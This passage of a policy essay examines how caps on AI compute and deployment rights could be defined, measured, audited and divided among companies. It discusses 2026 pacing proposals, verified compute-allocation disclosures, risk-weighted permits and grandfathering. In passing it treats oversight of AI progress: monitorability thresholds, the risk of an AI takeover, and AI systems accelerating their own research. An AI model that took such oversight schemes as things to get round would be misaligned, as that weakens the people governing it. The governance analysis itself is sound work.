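# Allocating compute and AI deployment rights, and moving from an old allocation to a new one

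## What compute and deployment rights are, and who holds them now

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It requires specialised chips, electricity to run them and data centres to house and cool them. It is usually measured in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or watts. A deployment right is permission to run an AI system or offer it to others, sometimes only up to a stated amount of capacity. Most holders of compute bought or rented it, and in most places they can put a model on the market without a licence. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed limits on both compute and deployment. Whoever limits compute must also decide how to divide the permitted amount among companies, some of which already hold a great deal and others none, and how that division can change later.

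### Why compute is scarce

Training builds a model. The developer feeds text and other data through it and adjusts its parameters, billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests or do work. One request takes very little compute, but a popular product receives requests around the clock.

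By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (the word-pieces that software cuts text into) takes about 6ND operations, and running it, which is called inference, takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed 3D tokens. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts, the model has to run in order to learn. Much the same chips do all of this work, so a company with a large stock of them can switch them from training its next model to serving its current one.

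The supply of compute grows slowly because only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and a data centre needs land, building permits and a very large power connection. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*, the site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a little more than an average American home draws.

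Rental prices show the shortage most plainly. Renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, on a one-year contract cost 60% more per hour in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The H100 dates from 2022, and ageing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent, so a rise of that size is hard to explain without a shortage.

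Cloud providers have also tightened their contract terms. They used to rent out clusters of chips without a long commitment, but Hindustan Times reports that they now want multiyear contracts, upfront payments often as high as 30%, and sometimes a guarantor. One startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator later opened its own cluster for such cases. A broker called San Francisco Compute looked for capacity in rural America and found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

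Some of this may be hoarding. Companies unsure of future supply have contracted for more compute than they need, and startups whose customers never came have had to resell the surplus. Several of the people who describe the shortage also sell or broker compute. The shortage still looks real, but the current price is not a reliable measure of how much compute the industry would use if buyers were confident of future supply.

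### Who allocates capacity today

Most allocation happens through private contracts. Besides the SpaceX lease, which could be worth up to $45 billion, The Decoder lists Anthropic's deals for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack. Some of these suppliers build competing models, and Musk's AI company, xAI, is a direct rival. Anthropic also approached Meta, which debated the request and declined for now. A developer's access to compute can thus depend on a competitor's goodwill, much as a research team's access within a company depends on the company's executives.

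Customers then receive smaller portions of the same capacity. After the SpaceX deal, Anthropic raised the limits for outside developers who build products on its Claude Opus models. The lowest tier went from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute, and the highest from 2 million to 10 million. Each of these developers in effect holds a small deployment quota that Anthropic can change.

Public bodies also control some access to compute. Export licences determine whether a foreign buyer may receive advanced chips, whatever it would pay. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were pressing in November for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Grid operators decide when a data centre gets its power, and they commonly study connection requests in roughly the order they arrive, so an early place in the queue is valuable.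 Public grants provide compute to researchers who could not afford to rent it. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024.

Permission to market a model is hardly rationed yet. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks, test the models and report serious incidents. According to Business Standard, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Any company that meets these requirements may enter the market, with no limit on the number of companies.

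A developer usually must pass several of these gates at once. Arcee, an open-source AI startup, had secured capital and capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed because the partner's data centre ran late. A right to chips would have helped Arcee little without a powered building to house them.

### Entitlements, caps, permits and grandfathering

Parking on a crowded residential street can illustrate most of the vocabulary of rationing. The council limits parking to 100 cars, which is the cap, and prints 100 stickers, each good for one car. A sticker is a permit, and it is tradable if households may sell it to their neighbours. A household with a recognised right to two stickers a year has an entitlement. If the council hands out the first stickers according to how many cars each household parked there last year, it is grandfathering, and there are none left for a family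 that moves in next month.

For AI, the cap would be the total compute that all holders may have or use in a period. Existing contracts don't entitle companies to a share of such a cap. Anthropic's lease at Colossus 1, for example, gives it a claim on SpaceX, but no share of a national or global cap, because nobody has set one. Grandfathering would turn such leases and purchases into shares at a time when a few companies lease or own very large amounts of compute.

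An allocation may have to change because a new limit is set below what holders already use, or because purposes shift and capacity that was adequate for one use may not qualify for another. For example, Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

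Concentration is a third ground, and Representative Pramila Jayapal has based a proposal on it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Each company would also need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

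Newcomers also complain that they must guess years ahead how much capacity to lease. The AI assistant startup Instinct raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, but it has to lease capacity, while its competitor Meta owns its own data centres. Instinct may go bankrupt if it leases too much, and it has to turn customers away if it leases too little.

### The debate in December 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a statement on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing, arguing that no company or country can easily slow down alone. The signatories agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, but in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international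 coordination to pace automated research*, he calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

The proposals became more specific in November. On the 22nd, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample of n tokens, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The log-perplexity is the average surprise:

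log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A lower perplexity score means better prediction. OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He did not name a first limit or a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea the same week.

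The use of perplexity as the measure drew quick criticism. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word. This spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens, which lowers the score per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Scoring per character on an agreed text would remove most of that problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises an objection that this change would not address: perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly alike despite almost three years of progress between them, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

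On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that there should be evolving limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. Its second is that developers should prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. It gave no number and named no enforcer. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in common rules, since in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

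The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under this legislation, the authorities could block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company. Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and test a short waiting period before new models help to build their successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

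Neither company proposed a compute quota. Under a binding cap on compute, a larger share for one holder means a smaller share for others. A capability threshold doesn't create this tradeoff, because any number of developers can reach a level just below it without limiting one another.

President Trump has resisted broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and keep others out, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His objection seems stronger against a grandfathered cap than against a capability threshold, because a threshold would stop the leading companies first.

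*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, questions whether the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The prospectus makes it more likely that Anthropic did delay something, since false statements there carry legal risk, but it doesn't let outsiders check the dates.

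There are also serious arguments against any cap. Amodei wants development to slow, but he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because the benefits in medicine and science are large. A tight cap would have some of the same drawbacks. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this would not be guaranteed to work. A compute cap would also limit only the amount of compute, while developers keep getting more out of each unit. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted by thezvi, attributes a large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. Finally, a cap could restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and small buyers already struggle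 to find a cluster.

Congress has several bills before it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Its penalties run to 20 years in prison. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a narrower power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

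The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill uses compute only to help determine which systems it covers.

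Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a binding limit would require either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

No binding quota on the compute a company may hold or use appears to be in force anywhere. Export rules can restrict the chips that reach particular countries, but they do not cap how much compute a domestic company may use. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it relies on self-regulation and has no legal force. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

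## Choosing what to limit and how to count it

Someone has to decide what a cap counts before anyone can divide it. A company that owns few chips may rent many, and a company with many chips may use most of them to serve customers, leaving few for building its next model. The debate on pacing has been vague about this. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows how pacing would work, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want.

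### Units of account

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. A few firms dominate key steps of chip production. Finally, companies can report computing power as a number that inspectors can check, although regulators still have to choose which number to use.

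The simplest right would be a right to own chips. Manufacturers know whom they sold to, and export-licensing offices see many of the shipments, so a government could keep a register of owners without entering a data centre. But the register wouldn't show who rents the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap for Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute comes from such remote access, all of which a count of Chinese-owned chips would miss.

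A right to chip-hours covers use rather than possession. A thousand chips running for a 30-day month use 720,000 chip-hours, whoever owns them. Cloud providers already meter their customers this way and could report the totals, while a company with its own data centres would have to supply its own logs. Because chips differ in speed, the regulator also needs a conversion table, and setting the ratios takes judgement. A new chip might be three times as fast as an H100 at training and five times as fast at inference, so a single ratio has to favour one use or the other.

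Lawmakers have mostly counted the operations in a single training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. By the 6ND rule, a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Only the developer knows the parameter and token counts for certain, though outsiders can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

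This count leaves out the experiments before the training run, which can use more compute than the run itself, and everything the model does afterwards. It also depends on where one run ends and the next begins. Some dangerous models may never reach the threshold. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little compute among the limits of regulating compute.

Electricity is the easiest quantity to check from outside, because the utility meters it and a large site is hard to hide. Companies already describe their size in gigawatts. OpenAI's capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. But a meter reading doesn't distinguish training from inference, or AI from ordinary cloud storage. A limit in watts would also let a company do more computing each time it switched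 to more efficient chips.

The choice of unit also affects how fast a company seems to grow. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year when measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* values the company's stock of compute in dollars and puts the growth at about 2.2 times a year. Some of the difference may come from method rather than the unit, but a regulator who set a cap by extrapolating one series would get a very different number than by extrapolating the other.

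A deployment right would most naturally cover inference, measured either in tokens or in chip-hours spent on requests. Bornstein and Bedi have proposed an inference cap. Providers have billing records for paid inference. Limiting only customer use would do little to slow research, and could free chips for it. Limiting all inference would also limit a good deal of research, since reinforcement learning and a company's own coding agents both involve running models.

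The remaining candidate is the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. This comes closest to what supporters of pacing want to slow, and limiting it still lets a company serve as many customers as it likes. It is also the hardest to measure, because no meter or invoice records what a computation was for. The company has to classify its own work and let somebody check it.

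### An audited account of where the compute goes

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how such a check could work. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They propose regular, independently audited reports on how a company uses its compute, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, followed by a cap on the share that goes to capabilities.

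The company first logs every workload in a database, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry includes the user, the type of chip and the time window. For inference, the company also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results will be used in training. For research jobs, it records the code, the datasets, and pointers to any AI agent that launched the job and to any further jobs that the job launched. Without those pointers, an auditor could not trace a chain of automated jobs back to its purpose. For customers whose contracts provide that no transcripts are kept, the log contains only the quantities.

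Next the company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Capabilities compute is any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also helps safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports these activities. The company also estimates how much of its capacity was idle because it was kept as spares, was down, or was in racks not yet in use.

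Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute to advance capabilities much. That condition is hard to meet because some research, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful.

The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the overall split, the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the non-capabilities side, drawn in proportion to their compute, so that readers can judge the classification. Larsen and Dean want the disclosure to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with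 the safety framework that SB 53 already requires and move later to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the report. Misreporting is the main risk, and Larsen and Dean consider their basic procedure too weak to withstand it. They estimate that more robust auditing would limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%.

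The auditing could be useful even without a cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every form of pacing depends on it, because a company could use unaudited chips to break almost any restriction. Such restrictions include a ban on large training runs and a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such a delay as about equal to a compute cap or slightly worse. Lifland belongs to the same group as Larsen and Dean, so his support is not an independent check on their design.

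Larsen and Dean illustrate the reallocation with a company that limits capabilities to 20%:

| Use of the company's compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer traffic later used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

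The column without pacing is fairly realistic. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The 66% is a share of dollars rather than chip-hours, and it includes safety research, which Larsen and Dean would count separately where it doesn't advance capabilities. Anthropic's capabilities share as they define it is therefore probably somewhat lower.

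The filing also gives some idea of what a cap would cost. A cap of 15 per cent of $8.95 billion would be $1.34 billion, while at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could probably sell part of the freed capacity, since it says customer demand exceeds its compute. It took in $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs. But if every frontier company moved chips to customers at once, the price of inference would fall, and today's margins would be a poor guide to what the freed capacity would earn.

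Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up a more durable regime. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

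A cut from 66% to 15% would divide research compute by 4.4 but cause a delay of only a year, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the previous one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. If a step took ten times as much, dividing compute by 4.4 would set a company back by about two-thirds of a step. This makes the cap a weaker brake, but it also means that a country that paces alone gives up less of its lead than the size of the cut suggests.

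Larsen and Dean address frontier AI companies, and an appendix covers how a regulator could limit pacing to those companies. Each company would account for all the compute it uses, including the chips that serve customers. The link to SB 53 suggests a starting point for the threshold, since that law places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup below such a threshold could put all its compute into research.

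### What a uniform percentage does

Suppose three companies have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and a regulator lets each use at most 20% of its compute for capabilities research. They may then use 10, 6 and 4 units. Total compute for capabilities research falls to 20 units, but the largest company still has two and a half times as much as the smallest.

A uniform percentage is thus a form of grandfathering. Grandfathering normally uses a past baseline period, so a company can't raise its entitlement by growing, but here the entitlement follows current capacity. Under a 20% limit, a company that wants one more unit for research can buy five more and use the other four to serve customers. This is easiest for companies with a large existing business or cheap capital. An entrant with one unit can use only 0.2 for research, which may be too little to train a competitive model.

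A company's permitted research compute therefore depends heavily on which chips count towards its total. If the company could include the chips that run its search engine or rank its advertisements, it would be allowed more research compute without any change in its AI business. A regulator would have to apply the same rule to every company, even though companies with different businesses would want different rules.

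A percentage cap also lets research grow along with the industry. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.2-fold growth a year, a company that cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute would be back at its original amount of research compute in a little under two years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a data centre and using it, so the return could take longer. The company would still have much less research compute than it would have had without the cap, but more than its regulator might expect a cap to allow.

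Another option is to cap compute at a fixed amount. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute as one of a set of restrictions. In the example above, a cap of 6 units per company would leave all three with 6, so the smallest could do as much research as the largest. Buying more chips would not raise anyone's cap. The largest company would lose the most, so it has reason to prefer the percentage.

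### Conditional limits and minimum shares

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would wait for evidence of danger before imposing a limit. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

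Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they want measures that do little harm if the danger never materialises. They also want to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. A uniform percentage does badly at limiting concentration because it preserves existing concentration. It does better at protecting cautious developers, provided that every company obeys it.

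Whether waiting is wise depends on how early anyone would notice that a threshold had been passed. In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's work on research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a team member, now thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

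If specialists with unusual access were surprised, a regulator without that access would probably find out even later. Outsiders also can't fully check the finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but the company had redacted a lot. This seems a good reason to build the measurement system before choosing between a conditional limit and a permanent one.

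A conditional limit would also divide compute differently. It might restrict the leading company for months but not its rivals, which could use that time to catch up. The leader would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold or to dispute the measurement. Lifland notes that a company could be restricted one week and not the next.

A regulator can also set minimums for other uses and leave the remainder for capabilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. The companies with 50, 30 and 20 units would have up to 2.5, 1.5 and 1, so minimums preserve the old ranking, as a cap does.

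The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. If it produced useful safety work, the government would raise it to about 25%. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, so it would have companies publish the code and results by default. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the findings with its competitors.

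Publication could make the safety work less relevant, because researchers might avoid testing the company's real production code for fear of exposing it. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions case by case. It still expects some safety research to improve capabilities, so its model of the policy adds 5 percentage points for this spillover, raising the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%.

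The customer minimum needs its own rules, because customer traffic can also help a developer. Companies would have to agree not to train on that traffic and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. If the minimum were set at 100%, the policy would become a pause, because every chip would be either serving customers or idle.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the main weakness of any constant percentage is that most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research, so in principle it prefers limits based on risk assessments. It argues for percentages because they apply equally to all frontier companies, which would make it hard for a government to use them against a company it dislikes.

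### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, tries to combine a count of compute with a judgement of risk. A regulator would define high-stakes training runs, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run and could trade them. The number would depend on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluations would inform:

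permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no figures, so suppose two companies each plan a run of 100 units. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150. At $1 million a permit, the second company pays $70 million more for the same amount of computing. It will improve its safeguards if that costs less than the permits it would save.

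With the multiplier, the amount of compute the cap allows depends on how evaluators score developers. With 600 permits in circulation, developers could use 750 units of compute if they all had a multiplier of 0.8, but only 400 if they all had 1.5. If evaluators became more generous over the years, the industry could train more without a public decision to raise the cap. A regulator could prevent this by rescaling the multipliers so that they always average 1, but each company's cost would then depend partly on how its rivals scored.

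So it matters a great deal who sets the weight, and Christoph does not settle this. Evaluators paid by the developers would have a reason to be lenient. A government office could be strict, but it could also change a company's multiplier for political reasons, which would be hard to prove. Even a small change could cost the company tens of millions of dollars. A partial remedy comes from the AI Futures Project's risk assessment scheme, in which several independent assessors each score every company and the regulator averages their scores, using the same weights for every company.

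The multiplier also weakens part of Christoph's case. He favours compute because it is a physical quantity that inspectors can verify, whereas judgements about a model's capabilities are subjective, but a safety rating is subjective too. He acknowledges that risk-weighted capital rules in banking face similar problems. Regulators let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and the results varied so much that the Basel III reforms of 2017 put a floor under them. Safety ratings would be even harder to check, because nobody has a record of AI disasters comparable to the long records of loan defaults that bank supervisors could use to test the banks' models.

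Trading and the sale of permits raise separate questions, as do the permits for robots and compute in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Even a cap that every company obeys becomes looser as developers get more out of each operation. If this efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

effective compute = physical compute × gᵗ

If efficiency triples each year, the same number of operations can do three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. A company with a fixed limit of 100 units of compute could then do work that would have taken 900 units at the start, or repeat its original work with about 11.

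Uncertain estimates for language models mostly put the gain from better algorithms at around 3 to 3.5 times a year. If the gain were twofold each year, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of 4 in two years. If it were 3.5 times, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 12. These figures describe an industry without a cap, and a tight limit on research compute should slow the gains because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

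METR's finding suggests that the older estimates may now be too low, although METR measured capability, which also depends on the size of training runs and the quality of data. If the pace of efficiency gains alone had doubled, the ninefold loosening would take one year instead of two. At the ends of METR's interval, it would take about 18 or 8 months.

A cap measured in operations loosens only as algorithms improve, while a cap measured in watts also loosens as chips improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and chips did 40% more operations per watt each year, a power cap would permit almost 18 times as much effective compute after two years.

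Thresholds have the same problem. If a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations and training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a new model could match one trained at the threshold with only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. More companies could then reach that ability without meeting the law's requirements. This would help entrants, but it would also spread any dangerous capability more widely.

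The best argument for limiting research compute as well as training runs is that if a regulator only delays large runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms. Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities once the runs resume, or that other countries could steal them first. A cap on the capabilities share slows these improvements, at least inside the companies it covers.

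A regulator can also tighten the cap over time. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjusting the required shares to match. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a cap meant to hold effective compute constant would need to fall from 100 units to 33 after one year and 11 after two. A company whose permit stated a fixed number of operations would lose two-thirds of its entitlement in the first year.

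## Dividing the first allocation among companies

A cap doesn't determine how much each company may use. In the earlier example, three companies, A, B and C, have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. Suppose they use all of it each year, and a fourth company, D, has a promising product but no compute yet. The regulator sets the cap at 90 units and issues 90 permits, each allowing one unit of use for a year. Even if D gets no permits, A, B and C have to cut their use by a total of 10 units.

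### Five ways to divide 90 permits

Existing holders usually prefer grandfathering. If H is a company's use in the baseline period and γ is the fraction that the regulator allows, then:

permits = γ × H

At 90%, A gets 45 permits, B 27, C 18 and D none. The regulator needs only one past figure for each company and doesn't have to judge what the compute was for. But a company that had already cut waste gets fewer permits than if it had stayed wasteful.

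Benchmarking corrects for this by giving each company permits equal to its output multiplied by a standard amount of compute per unit of output. Suppose A, B and C answer 40, 30 and 30 billion customer requests a year. On average they use one unit of compute per billion requests, but A uses 1.25 and C only 0.67. The regulator could set the benchmark at 90% of the average, a level California has used in its carbon market, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). A then gets 36 permits, B 27 and C 27. C can sell some of its permits, while A has to use less compute or buy more permits. Output is hard to define, however. One tonne of steel is much like another, but a request for a recipe takes far less work than a request to repair a large program, and research has no obvious output at all.

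The regulator could also sell the permits, which requires no information about the past. Suppose the price settles at $1 million per permit and A buys 40, B 25, C 17 and D 8. The public receives $90 million, and D enters on the same terms as the other companies. Existing companies must now pay for something they used to do without a permit. Bornstein and Bedi fear that AI companies would move abroad to avoid this cost, as carbon regulators fear steelmakers will, but they offer no evidence of AI companies doing so.

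With equal shares, each of the four companies gets 22.5 permits. Bornstein and Bedi consider this unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users but would get no more than the much smaller Harvey AI. OpenAI might have to turn users away. Equal shares also reward companies for splitting up. If A became two companies, each of the five would get 18 permits, and A's owners would have 36. The regulator would therefore need to know who controls each company.

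Finally, a panel could award permits on merit, for example by ranking applications on safety and public benefit and filling them in order. Suppose the existing companies ask for their current use, D asks for 10 units, and the panel ranks D first, then C, B and A. D, C and B get everything they asked for, and A gets the remaining 30. If the panel reversed the ranking, A would get 50 and D nothing. Awarding permits on merit lets a regulator favour careful developers directly, but companies would lobby the panel and challenge its decisions in court because the ranking affects their allocations so much.

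| Rule | A | B | C | D | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering at 90% | 45 | 27 | 18 | 0 | Past use |
| Benchmarking | 36 | 27 | 27 | 0 | Output, and a standard of efficiency |
| Sale at $1 million | 40 | 25 | 17 | 8 | Only the bids |
| Equal shares | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | Which companies have the same owner |
| Merit | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | The quality of each application |

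D gets nothing under the first two rules unless the regulator reserves some permits for newcomers.

### Choosing a baseline period

The United States already grandfathers permits for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), cooling agents that strongly warm the climate. Judge Pan (2025), in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the method. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes each company's three highest years of production or consumption between 2011 and 2019 and averages them. Then it divides the pool of permits in proportion:

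permits = pool × (company's average ÷ sum of all companies' averages)

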